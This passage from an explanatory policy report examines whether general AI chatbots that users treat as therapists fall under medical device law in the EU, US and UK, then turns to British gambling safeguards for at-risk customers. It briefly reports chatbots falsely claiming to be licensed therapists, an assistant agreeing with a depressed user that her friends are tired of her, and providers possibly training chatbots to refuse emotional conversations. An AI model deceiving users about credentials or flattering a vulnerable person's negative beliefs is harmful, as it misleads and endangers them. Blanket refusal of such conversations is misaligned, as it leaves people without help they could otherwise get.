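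How a regulator treats a therapist persona depends a lot on who created it. If the provider lists a character called "Therapist" in its menu, a regulator could treat the name as a promotional claim because it suggests treatment. The FDA's briefing paper cites a *PC Mag* review of a therapist persona in Grok, xAI's general chatbot. If a user tells the chatbot to act as a therapist, the provider has made no claim, although an American regulator could still ask why the design allows it.

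Sometimes the claim appears in the chatbot's own output. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin told an FDA advisory committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). It is unclear whether a model-generated sentence is a statement by the manufacturer. A company that never wrote or saw the sentence can reasonably argue that it is not. That argument gets weaker if the company knows its product often makes such claims and leaves it unchanged.

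Tailored treatment advice is the hardest case, because a chatbot can start giving it without the company deciding that it should. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that the model alone can cause significant shifts in a product's behaviour. In the United States, a pattern of advice about doses or treatment plans could count as design evidence of intended use. In the EU, such a pattern does not clearly fit the definition of intended purpose in Article 2(12), unless the provider also promotes the feature.

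Even after one of these acts, a regulator would have to decide how much of the product counts as a medical device. American law, like *Snitem*, allows one function of a program to be a device while the rest is not. This works for hospital software with separate modules, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot, where the same model writes client emails and gives advice on panic attacks, often in the same conversation.

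### How much a disclaimer counts

Providers' terms of use state that their chatbots do not give medical advice, which may affect whether the chatbots count as medical devices. The terms also cap liability, at $100 for OpenAI and Anthropic and $500 for Google, according to The Medical Republic's *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?*. These caps do not affect whether a chatbot is a device.

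In the EU, a disclaimer in a chatbot's small print matters legally because it is part of the information that determines the product's purpose under the law. A provider would lose most of the disclaimer's benefit if its marketing contradicted it.

Under American law, a disclaimer is one piece of evidence among several about a product's intended use, and the FDA has often found it unconvincing. In 2024 the agency sent warning letters to companies that sold weight-loss drugs labelled "for research use only", because the companies' websites showed that the drugs were meant for people to take. In 2025 it warned Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop said the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the disclaimer did not change the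 intended use.

The Whoop letter is probably the closest the FDA has come to classifying a consumer product by what it does. The agency then partly retreated in its January 2026 wellness guidance, which allows some wearables to report blood pressure estimates without regulation, under conditions that include not guiding treatment. A general chatbot is also less closely tied to medicine than a blood pressure reading. Its disclaimer is usually consistent with its marketing but conflicts with how a minority of its users behave.

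The British workshop's delegates went further and considered disclaimers such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient. They thought a product's actual functionality and risks should decide whether it counts as a medical device. That would be a large change, because the law relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

Whether a disclaimer protects users is a separate question. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the FDA's committee that the app repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they must use it alongside professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, doubted that people who avoid therapy would follow these warnings.

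### General chatbots at the edge of official reviews

The FDA's committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that the meeting would cover only devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, not broadly available tools. This left out the general chatbots that people were already using. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health, so the committee was advising on a class of product with no authorised members.

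Bhatt's remark set the agenda for one meeting and was not a ruling that general chatbots fall outside the law. Several members of the public raised general chatbots anyway. Agnew and Ong described widespread unregulated use of general-purpose models and asked the FDA to act on deceptive claims about therapy. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, an organisation for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted the agency to regulate companion chatbots as devices. Zuckerman criticised the distinction between wellness and treatment, arguing that a vulnerable user may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Hull defended existing policy and asked the committee to affirm that wellness products using generative AI can be low risk.

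The FDA has since shown little interest in regulating general chatbots. When the agency issued the January 2026 guidances, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said in an interview that companies whose software simply provides information could do so without FDA regulation, citing ChatGPT and Google as examples.

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up, published its recommendations in September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission proposed updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when the law covers software. The MHRA's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), emphasises staged authorisation of new models, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. Neither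 account mentions general-purpose models, and both are mainly about AI that hospitals and clinicians use, or that a manufacturer already presents as a device.

MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026. The wording of the new definition could matter a great deal to chatbot providers. If it still refers to the manufacturer's stated purpose, however clearly, the regulatory status of general chatbots will not change. They would come much closer to regulation if it referred to what software does for its user.

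### Should function decide?

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, is a leading advocate of classifying chatbots by function. In *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues argued that chatbots used in patient care already fall under device law, and that they were too unreliable to win approval. Gilbert and other researchers argued in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck and talks like a duck then it is a medically regulated duck* (2025) that software that behaves like a therapist should face medical regulation whatever its maker calls it.

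In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave two language models the FDA's criteria for decision support that falls outside device regulation. They told the models to stay within those criteria and presented clinical scenarios. The models still readily produced the kind of advice the FDA regulates, especially in emergencies. Instructing the model was therefore not a reliable way to keep a product from counting as a medical device.

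The experiment doesn't establish that general chatbots are devices. Its criteria came from an exclusion for professional software, and output that resembles a device's is only one piece of evidence of what a company intended. Weissman and colleagues concluded that regulation may be needed if such models are formally deployed in clinical care, a narrower claim than their title might suggest.

One argument for classifying a chatbot by its maker's purpose is that the statutes all refer to what a product is intended for. The EU's exemption for general-purpose software would mean very little if use by patients were enough to cancel it. A test based only on whether a product provides health information would also cover the search engines, encyclopedias and self-help books that people consult about depression. Finally, a company can plan around a rule about its own claims, but under a rule about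 function it might learn too late that what its customers typed had made its product an illegal device.

Supporters of the functional test can answer the point about breadth fairly well. A book gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot composes advice from one person's symptoms and history, as Philips's software did with prescriptions. They can also point out that providers have some control over function. The British workshop suggested restricting a product to predefined uses, disabling diagnostic output in non-clinical tools and directing people who mention something high-risk to professionals. A provider could use such controls to avoid making a medical device.

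It is less clear how classifying these chatbots as devices would affect users. If Gilbert and colleagues were right that the chatbots could not win approval, classification would amount to a ban on this use, at least until the technology or the approval process changed. Providers would probably respond by ending conversations about mental health, which could harm people with no other source of help, though how much is unknown. The workshop's delegates thought strict controls on regulated tools could push patients towards general chatbots that have none, so they recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice altogether. That would protect the regulated tools, but the effect on patients would depend on whether they could get those tools and would want to use them.

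The functional view describes current law poorly in the EU and Britain. It fits the United States better, because design counts as evidence there, but no American court has applied it to a general chatbot. The view makes more sense as a proposal for reform, in which case legislators would need a threshold. They could cover software that regularly and foreseeably gives individual treatment advice, and exclude software that does so only occasionally.

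### The worked case

The EU Medical Device Regulation almost certainly does not cover the assistant used by the woman in the worked case, because nothing in the assistant's label, instructions or marketing gives it a medical purpose. Current British rules lead to the same result.

In the United States, the FDA would have slightly more evidence for treating the assistant as a device. The assistant's design is part of that evidence, because it remembers her diagnosis and offers therapy-style exercises and worksheets. The provider's knowledge that others use it similarly would add to the case. The provider's consistent marketing and the small share of conversations that resemble hers weigh against it. The FDA would probably not treat the assistant as a device. If it did, it might decide not to enforce the device rules for the exercises, which are close to its "skill of the day" example.

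A functional test could change the outcome, because the assistant has information about the user's recurrent depression and offers her therapeutic techniques. The exercises and worksheets would make it a device, but they probably didn't harm her. The harm more likely came from the assistant agreeing that her friends are tired of her, which is not treatment and which a companion chatbot with no therapeutic content could also do. If classification depended on therapeutic output, the provider could escape regulation by removing the worksheets, without changing the assistant's tendency to agree.

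Under current law, a small change in the provider's marketing would affect the assistant's classification more than anything she typed. If the provider advertised on its app-store page that the assistant "remembers how you've been feeling and helps you sleep better", it could still argue that it was selling a wellness product. The same software would very likely be a medical device in all three systems if the provider promised help with managing depression.

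## What would medical device rules require of a general chatbot?

If the provider in the worked case started advertising its assistant as help for depression and the assistant became a medical device, the provider's duties would depend on the assistant's risk class. In both the EU and the United States, the class rises with the harm a wrong answer could do.

### Device classes in the EU

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation determines the class of most software. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rule and examines how design choices change the legal status of a chatbot for people recovering from strokes.

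| Class | Medical software it covers | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Anything the higher classes leave out | The manufacturer certifies itself |
| IIa | Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors the body's processes | Notified body reviews documents |
| IIb | The same, where an error could seriously worsen someone's health | Notified body also carries out audits |
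| III | The same, where an error could cause death or irreversible harm | Notified body carries out full audits |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has approved to check products. An assistant that advises individuals on treating their depression would be at least Class IIa, and could easily be higher because depression carries a risk of suicide. Marsfeldt and colleagues think Class III may be right for software that suggests treatment directly to patients, without a clinician, where life is at risk. An integrated product takes the class of its riskiest function, so an assistant's work on spreadsheets would come under the same controls as its advice on depression unless the provider could separate the two functions. The rules may change, since the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move some software into lower classes.

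From Class IIa upwards, the notified body reviews the provider's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. It also reviews the clinical evaluation, which must show that the product works as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A substantial change typically requires another review and more clinical evidence.

Once a chatbot is on the market, its provider must report serious incidents to national authorities, within 15 days in most cases and within 10 if someone has died. This works well for an infusion pump, because hospital staff see it fail. A chatbot provider may never hear that a user has gone into hospital, and the user's doctors may not know about the chatbot.

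An AI product in Class IIa or above is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, so its provider must manage risks, reduce bias, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Oversight is difficult to arrange for a chatbot that people use alone at night. Under the Act, a chatbot outside device law mostly has to tell users that they are talking to AI.

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The previous date for medical devices was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, which adds that the Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent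 ones.

### The American routes

American law has three classes of medical device, and most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the briefing paper for the November 2025 committee meeting, describes the routes to market for the others. A device of low to moderate risk can use a 510(k) notification if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, the maker can request a De Novo classification, which creates a new type of device, usually with special controls such as clinical testing and warnings. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison to an existing device.

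The FDA has a category for computerised behavioural therapy, but it covers only tools that supplement a patient's usual care under supervision. A chatbot used on its own would probably need a De Novo classification or premarket approval. Zuckerman told the committee that both routes should require randomised trials.

For products that change, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker describes its planned changes, the limits they must stay within, and how it will monitor the results. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A plan could reasonably cover adjustments to a filter that detects suicidal messages. It is harder to see how one could cover replacing the whole model, because a new model may behave differently in ways nobody could have listed beforehand.

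Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

### What the FDA's committee asked for

The FDA asked its committee to consider a hypothetical case. A doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depression. The patient is tearful at times because of growing stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a language model for the patient to use alone at home. The chatbot is approved to treat major depression in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

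Committee members thought such a product could shorten waits and reach more people, according to FDA's summary of the meeting. They wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, which is what the Therabot trial used. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so a trial of this kind can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention and hope. Members also asked for:

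- few exclusions, so that the participants resemble real patients
- measures of how people function in daily life, in addition to the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire
- a count of how often the chatbot misses signs of danger
- testing in steps, beginning under clinicians' supervision.

They wanted the maker to monitor the product after release for declining performance, overuse and use beyond the approved purpose. Patients and clinicians would need a clear way to report harm. The label would have to disclose that the therapist is software, explain how to get urgent help and warn against excessive use.

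Monitoring for overuse would probably have helped the woman in the worked case more than any of the other measures. A count of missed danger signs might not have included her case, because the assistant gave her the helpline number.

Members became much more cautious when the FDA took the doctor out of the scenario. They would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They did not think AI could reliably diagnose depression alone, since that involves ruling out other illnesses and judging the risk of suicide. They saw the greatest risk in a product that diagnoses and treats several conditions in people who feel sad and have not seen a doctor. Many people already use general chatbots in a fairly similar way, though most probably don't ask for a diagnosis.

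At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health. Marsfeldt and colleagues, writing in November 2026, knew of no purely generative model certified in Europe as a medical device for any condition. They do describe a Class IIb chatbot, Prof. Valmed, which supports decisions about diagnosis and treatment by retrieving answers from a controlled set of documents. Its maker can trace each answer to a source, which the provider of a general chatbot mostly can't do.

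### What would a trial be a trial of?

A drug trial tests a fixed substance against a particular illness, but a general chatbot has no particular illness to treat, its provider replaces the model within months, and its possible replies are unlimited.

The provider could freeze one version and test it on people with depression. Recruiting, treating and following up patients might easily take a year, and by then the public would be using a different model. The provider could keep the tested version available for patients, but older versions are sometimes less safe, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 on conversations about suicide showed. A rule that held back an update until a new trial finished could leave patients with the less safe version.

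Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. Many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so the FDA expects the comparison group to use a sham product that matches the real one except for the therapeutic element. Therabot's therapeutic element is identifiable because experts wrote its training material around cognitive behavioural therapy. In a general chatbot, nobody can say which part is the treatment. The British trial of GPT-4o came close to a sham design by having its control group chat about hobbies.

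Even a successful trial would be too small to rule out rare disasters. Some speakers at the FDA's meeting therefore wanted regulators to examine a company's methods as well as its product. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, argued that developers should test their models continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted companies to give outside researchers direct access to their models to simulate crises and check the replies. Such checks seem the most workable approach for a product that changes so often, but regulators would be trusting a procedure instead of requiring proof that patients benefit. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen objected that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could evaluate constantly changing systems at all.

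### The dilemma over safeguards

Marsfeldt and colleagues found that making a chatbot safer can bring it under stricter regulation. Their stroke patients fill in health questionnaires at home, some of which include questions about thoughts of self-harm. When patients returned these forms by post, the answers took weeks to arrive and nobody expected an immediate response. A chatbot can respond at once, so not responding may look like neglect.

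If the chatbot is a medical device, its manufacturer must reduce foreseeable risks, and ignoring users' answers could break that rule. If the chatbot only collects answers for statistics, it normally falls outside device law, but the manufacturer could still be liable for negligence under national law. Some safeguards that would reduce this liability would also turn the chatbot into a device. Marsfeldt and colleagues compare four responses.

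| Response | Likely effect on legal status | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out questions about self-harm | None | May be negligent if the patients are known to be at higher risk |
| Show everyone a standard message with a helpline | Generally none | The patient has to act on it |
| Alert a clinician automatically | Device, probably Class IIb | Takes the choice away from the patient, and may discourage honest answers |
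| Provide crisis counselling | Possibly Class III | Current models may not meet the requirements |

The standard message avoids the dilemma because pointing someone to help without assessing them is not a medical function. It is also the weakest of the three responses that act on the patient's answer. These are the views of design researchers and legal scholars on a hypothetical product for one group of patients, and regulators or courts could disagree.

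The liability half of the dilemma also applies to general chatbots. Their providers do not ask users about suicide, but OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users are suicidal, which makes it hard to argue that providers could not foresee messages about suicide.

The other half carries over less clearly. Under the European test, a provider can argue that a safety feature exists to keep an ordinary product safe and has no medical purpose. This argument is convincing for a helpline message, but would be less so for a system that scored each user's risk over several weeks and alerted a relative or a crisis team. That is because Marsfeldt and colleagues regard systematic assessment of a user's own information, followed by advice tailored to the case, as a strong sign of a device. A general chatbot has no clinician whose decisions the alert would inform, which helps the provider's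 case. In the United States the argument is riskier because a product's design counts as evidence of its intended use.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the provider to show a helpline number and do nothing more. The assistant in the worked case did that several times, and it did not help. Legislators could remove this incentive fairly easily by stating that a safety feature does not in itself make a product a medical device.

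### Approval in stages

Britain's National Commission proposed a way to approve AI devices before the evidence on them is complete. Under the proposal, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates, a new model would be used under close supervision and tight limits, then get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely. The commission also wanted the MHRA to authorise some changes in advance, much as the FDA does. HTN reports that the commission was concerned that many makers currently classify their own AI products as Class I, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood.

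The government has promised to explore staged authorisation. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that draft guidance on managing changes is due by December 2026, and a plan for carrying out all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

Staged approval handles changing models well, because evidence builds up while people use the product. But the commission expected supervision to come from partners such as healthcare providers that can show they are ready to use AI. No such organisation supervises the conversation when someone confides in ChatGPT at home. A company could release a new model to a small share of its users first, but a regulator would still have to decide who supervises those users and what happens when one is in danger.

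The MHRA's AI in Mental Health Airlock is at an earlier stage. The agency and NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, opened it to applications in November 2026. It is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work out together what evidence and safeguards a new kind of product needs. The MHRA describes its aim as practical learning, so taking part is not a form of approval. Funding for the wider programme runs until autumn 2028, according to Medical Device Network. The Airlock could produce useful methods for testing chatbots, but a company that denies any medical purpose has little obvious reason to apply.

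### Regulating only a health mode

A provider could also put its mental health functions in a separate mode and seek approval for that mode alone. Marsfeldt and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which an ordinary wellbeing chatbot uses a certified medical component only when needed. The device rules then apply to the component, and the provider can keep changing everything else. Regulators may still assess the whole product if the parts are closely integrated or the provider markets them as one.

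A separate mode would solve much of the trial problem. It could have one purpose, such as treating mild depression in adults, and a model that changes only under an agreed plan. But it would be hard to get people to use it. The woman in the worked case was drafting an email when she first complained about her manager, so she would have had no reason to open a depression mode. The general assistant could offer to transfer her, but it would first have to detect that she needed it, which again raises the question of how much assessment makes a product a device. If she declined, she could carry on in the unregulated part.

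### If providers refused these conversations

Emotional conversations are a small part of a general chatbot's traffic. If they required the company to run trials, undergo audits and file incident reports, it might well train the chatbot to refuse such conversations. This is a prediction, because no device regulator has put a general chatbot provider in this position, but the company would have a clear incentive to avoid those requirements.

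People who already have a therapist or close friends would lose least from refusals. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the FDA's committee that digital tools help most when people are receiving no other care. Her evidence came from products built for mental health, so it may not hold for general chatbots. But it suggests that refusals would do the most harm to people without other care, such as the FDA's hypothetical patient, who rejects therapy but would accept software. Committee members worried that poorer patients might get chatbots while others got human care. If chatbot providers refused to help and no approved product replaced their chatbots, some of those poorer patients would get neither.

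Refusal would also be hard to carry out well. A chatbot that stopped at the first mention of a feeling would be useless for a tense work email, while one that waited for clearer signs might break off just when a user had come to depend on it. Some users would move to models they can download and run themselves, with no provider watching for a crisis. Device law cannot solve this problem, because it regulates the products companies choose to sell and cannot require them to offer one.

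## How do gambling rules protect customers at risk, and do they work?

Gambling seriously harms a minority of the people who do it. British law lets companies sell it without proof that it benefits anyone, but only under a licence that requires them to protect customers at risk.

The three licensing objectives in the Gambling Act 2005 are to keep crime out of gambling, keep it fair and open, and protect vulnerable people. An online casino can't work out from such general objectives what to do about a customer who has been playing since midnight. The Act therefore requires the regulator, the Gambling Commission, to issue codes of practice, and makes compliance with their social responsibility provisions a condition of every operating licence. A company that breaks one of these provisions risks a financial penalty, prosecution or the loss of its licence. The Commission can also tighten a code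 without a new Act.

### Identify, act, evaluate

The main rule for online operators is Social Responsibility Code 3.4.3, which appears in full in the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*. It requires operators to monitor every customer for at least seven kinds of signs of harm from the moment an account opens. The examples below come from the Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), last updated in 2023.

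| Marker | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spending | Large deposits compared with other customers |
| Patterns of spending | Binges, rising deposits, large sums on payday |
| Time | Longer sessions, gambling overnight |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic bets, high stakes after a big win |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, complaints about losing, remarks about the effects of gambling |
| Use of control tools | Repeated time-outs, past self-exclusion, limits too high to mean anything |
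| Account details | Failed deposits, several payment methods, evasive answers |

Night-time play gets special attention because research has found the highest-risk customers are much more likely to gamble overnight. Operators must protect customers equally well at night and during the day, which in practice requires automated systems.

The Commission, much like the Financial Conduct Authority, defines vulnerability as a state that may be temporary. Operators do not have to ask every customer about illness or bereavement, but they must act on what they learn. If a customer mentions a recent death to customer service, the operator should review the account and watch it more closely. If a customer talks about harming themselves, staff need a procedure that can escalate to calling the emergency services.

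The guidance describes five levels of response:

1. The operator sends a pop-up or email about the customer's spending or about tools such as deposit limits, and monitors the account more closely.
2. Staff phone the customer, suggest sources of help and cut back direct marketing.
3. The operator requires the customer to set a spending limit, or hides some products.
4. The operator imposes a limit or a time-out itself, and stops direct marketing and new bonuses.
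5. The operator closes the account.

When a customer shows strong signs of harm, the operator must take strong action immediately rather than start with milder measures. Some of this action is automatic, and the customer can contest an automated decision and have a person review it.

Afterwards the operator must check whether the customer's behaviour changed, and do more if it did not. It must also test whether its whole approach works. To deter operators from ignoring customers at risk, the rules require the share of customers an operator contacts in a year to at least match the rate of problem gambling for the games it offers. This is a clever rule, but it sets no standard for what the contact achieves, so an operator could probably comply by sending many emails that customers don't read.

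### Checks on what customers can afford

A gambling operator can see how much a customer spends but not how much money they have. Since February 2025, the Gambling Commission's *Financial vulnerability check* has required operators to check a customer's finances once their deposits exceed their withdrawals by more than £150 in a rolling 30-day period. The operator searches public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy or a court judgment for debt. It does not have to repeat the check within 12 months.

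The Gambling Commission announced in *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) that operators will carry out a deeper check, using credit reference data on defaults, arrears and debt management plans. Its reason was that high-spending gamblers are two to five times more likely than the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year.

| Stage | Net deposits that trigger an assessment, age 25 and over | Under 25 and other high-risk groups |
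|---|---|---|
| First, largest operators only | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Even at the final stage, fewer than 3% of accounts should need a financial risk assessment. Rhodes (2026), writing for the Commission in *Financial risk assessments update*, explains that credit data is too sensitive for operators to see at lower levels of spending. A customer who is being ruined by gambling £200 at a time therefore has to rely on the simpler check and the ordinary markers for protection.

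In the early stages, the Commission will not punish an operator for failing to act on an assessment, although every existing duty still applies. This concession addresses operators' worry that the regulator might second-guess their decisions, but operators could also leave the new information unused for a while. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026), questions whether the scheme is proportionate and thinks the Commission has left significant problems unresolved.

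### Self-exclusion, and the Dutch version

Customers can also exclude themselves from online gambling by registering with Gamstop, the national scheme. Every licensed online operator in Britain must then refuse them. Gamstop (2026) reported that 614,738 people were on the register in July 2026, more than half of them for the maximum of five years. Registrations in the first half of 2026 were 16% higher than in the first half of 2025. The rise could mean that more people are in trouble, or that more of them have heard of the scheme.

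A newer system, GamProtect, lets operators share information about customers at serious risk, so that a person excluded by one company can also be protected at others. It covered 12,778 people in March 2026, according to the Gambling Commission's reply to an information request. The Commission held no figures on how many gambling attempts the system had blocked.

The Netherlands legalised online gambling in October 2021 and put a duty of care on licensed operators. They too must monitor how customers play and step in when they see signs of trouble. According to the gambling data company Blask, the Dutch trigger for an affordability check is €700 a month in net deposits. The exclusion registers differ more. Relatives or an operator can ask the Dutch regulator to put someone on its register, Cruks, against their will, whereas only the gambler can sign up to Gamstop.

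### What operators missed

A recent enforcement case shows how these duties can fail. In December 2025 four companies trading as Paddy Power and Betfair agreed to pay £2 million. According to the Gambling Commission's *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m for regulatory failures* (2025), one customer had gambled for 7 hours and 46 minutes in a single session, placing more than 300 bets worth £20,000. The length of the session and the pace of betting were markers of harm, but the companies' systems reacted only when the customer's losses reached a set amount. CMS's *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m following social responsibility failings* adds that the Commission expected the companies to block long overnight sessions automatically until staff could contact the customer.

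The Gambling Commission fined Platinum Gaming, which runs Unibet's British site, £10 million in October 2025, partly for weak controls on money laundering. The Commission's *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025) describes one customer who lost £5,000 within 24 hours of registering, and another who hit a monthly loss limit six times. The company's system did not identify the first as at risk, and nobody contacted the second, although both accounts showed clear warning signs.

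The smallest of these settlements is the most useful for understanding automated monitoring. QuinnBet agreed to pay £609,104 in August 2026, after the regulator examined how its alerts worked. The Gambling Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) explains that an alert for heavy losses went off only if the customer deposited again after passing the limit, so someone who paid in a large sum at the start could lose all of it without setting off the alert. Another customer placed about 4,800 bets in one day and 7,000 the next, and the algorithm flagged neither day. Most of the other warnings reached staff in a report the following morning.

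QuinnBet's staff made a different mistake when the software did work. It flagged one customer for the time they spent playing, but the reviewers checked the customer's finances instead and decided to "continue to monitor".

A similar habit cost the Rank Group's Grosvenor casinos £5 million in October 2026, in a case that also involved money laundering controls. Staff had treated customers' wealth or winning streaks as reasons for lighter checks (Tupikova, 2026, *Rank's Grosvenor Casinos to Pay £5m Over Money Laundering and Safer Gambling*), even though a rich customer can lose control of their gambling long before they run out of money.

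It is hard to say how well penalties deter operators. Platinum Gaming had already paid £2.9 million in 2023, and Paddy Power Betfair paid £490,000 that year for marketing to vulnerable customers. SBC News reported in June 2026 that enforcement had been less active that year than in 2022 to 2025, possibly because of a change of leadership at the regulator (*Betfred asserts plan in action after 900k Gambling Commission settlement*). How well a duty like this one works depends heavily on whether somebody inspects the systems operators use to meet it.

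### Do the safeguards reduce harm?

The evidence for phoning customers is stronger than for most alternatives. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, took customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending and sorted them into 1,003 groups of three similar people. In each group, one person was randomly chosen to get a phone call about their gambling, one to get a letter and one to get nothing. The researchers measured theoretical loss, the amount a person would expect to lose given their stakes and the house's advantage, so that a lucky week would not distort the result.

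| Contact | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

The 12-week figures appear in *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* and the 12-month figures in *Reaching Out to Big Losers*. Over a year, a call cut expected losses by about 23 percentage points more than doing nothing, and a letter by about 6. The published 12-month curves cover only the 596 groups in which the intervention went as planned, so the effect of trying to phone everyone may be smaller. Norsk Tipping is also unusual because the state owns it, so it has less reason than a private bookmaker to protect the income it gets from heavy losers. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, a Swedish study from 2024, stresses that few trials of such calls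 exist.

Results for automated measures are encouraging but mostly short-term. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* reviews studies of real account data, which found that pop-up messages led to more sessions ending early and that customers tended to gamble less after personal feedback on their spending. A compulsory 60-minute break reduced gambling for the rest of that day, and 15-minute breaks worked better than shorter ones. Most of these studies are by Michael Auer, Mark Griffiths and their collaborators, so independent replication would help. *What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* reports that caps on money work better than caps on time. It also cites an earlier survey of 105 publications, which found no data beyond 12 months.

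Detection algorithms are harder to assess because their benefit to customers depends on what the operator does next. They also wrongly flag many customers when the problem they look for is uncommon. Suppose 3% of an operator's 10,000 customers have a gambling problem, and its software catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It will flag 240 people who have a problem and 970 who do not. With so many false flags, the operator has good reason to start with a message or a call instead of closing the account. In the Norwegian trial, customers were selected with a simple ranking by spending.

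Self-exclusion has attracted the most research, and people often get round it. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed 997 online gamblers in Sweden, where a national register called Spelpaus covers all licensed operators. Seven per cent, or about 70 people, had used it. Of those, 38% had gambled anyway, commonly at online casinos, according to *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden*. The 38% is a rough figure because the group was so small. In the longitudinal study, 61% of self-excluded participants reported gambling at follow-up, but some of their exclusions may have ended by then, since an exclusion can be as short as a month.

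People who exclude themselves from gambling get around the ban mainly through unlicensed websites. In *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, a study of patients at a Swedish clinic, those who gambled despite excluding themselves were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions than those who stayed away. The register therefore seems to work least well for some of the people who most need it. Self-exclusion may work better with individual follow-up, as the population-level review found, but few people sign up.

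In much of this evidence, researchers infer harm from what a customer spends with one company, which is usually the only spending they can see. A customer who cuts their betting there by 30% may have moved the money elsewhere. Rhodes acknowledges that heavy-handed action could push people to other operators or the illegal market. The safeguards probably reduce gambling for some customers, at least for months, but nobody has shown convincingly that they prevent the debts, breakdowns and suicides that justify the duty.

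### Why gamblers rarely win in court

A customer who loses money because an operator ignored these duties cannot sue for that alone. Under section 24(8) of the Gambling Act, breaking a code does not by itself make anyone liable to civil proceedings. The customer needs some other legal claim, and judges have been reluctant to recognise one.

Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, lost about £2 million after asking the bookmaker William Hill to stop taking his bets. Staff agreed but failed to do it. In 2008 the English courts held that bookmakers owe no general duty to protect problem gamblers from themselves, although William Hill had taken on a narrower duty to Calvert by promising to exclude him. William Hill had broken that duty, but Calvert still lost the case because the judge found he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway.

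The High Court of Australia also ruled against Harry Kakavas, who lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's casino in Melbourne. He argued that Crown had unconscionably exploited his addiction. In 2013 the court rejected this, partly because he could still decide to stay away. It also required proof that Crown actually knew he was at a special disadvantage, so showing that an attentive casino might have noticed was not enough. The British licensing rule, by contrast, punishes operators for failing to look for signs that a customer is at risk.

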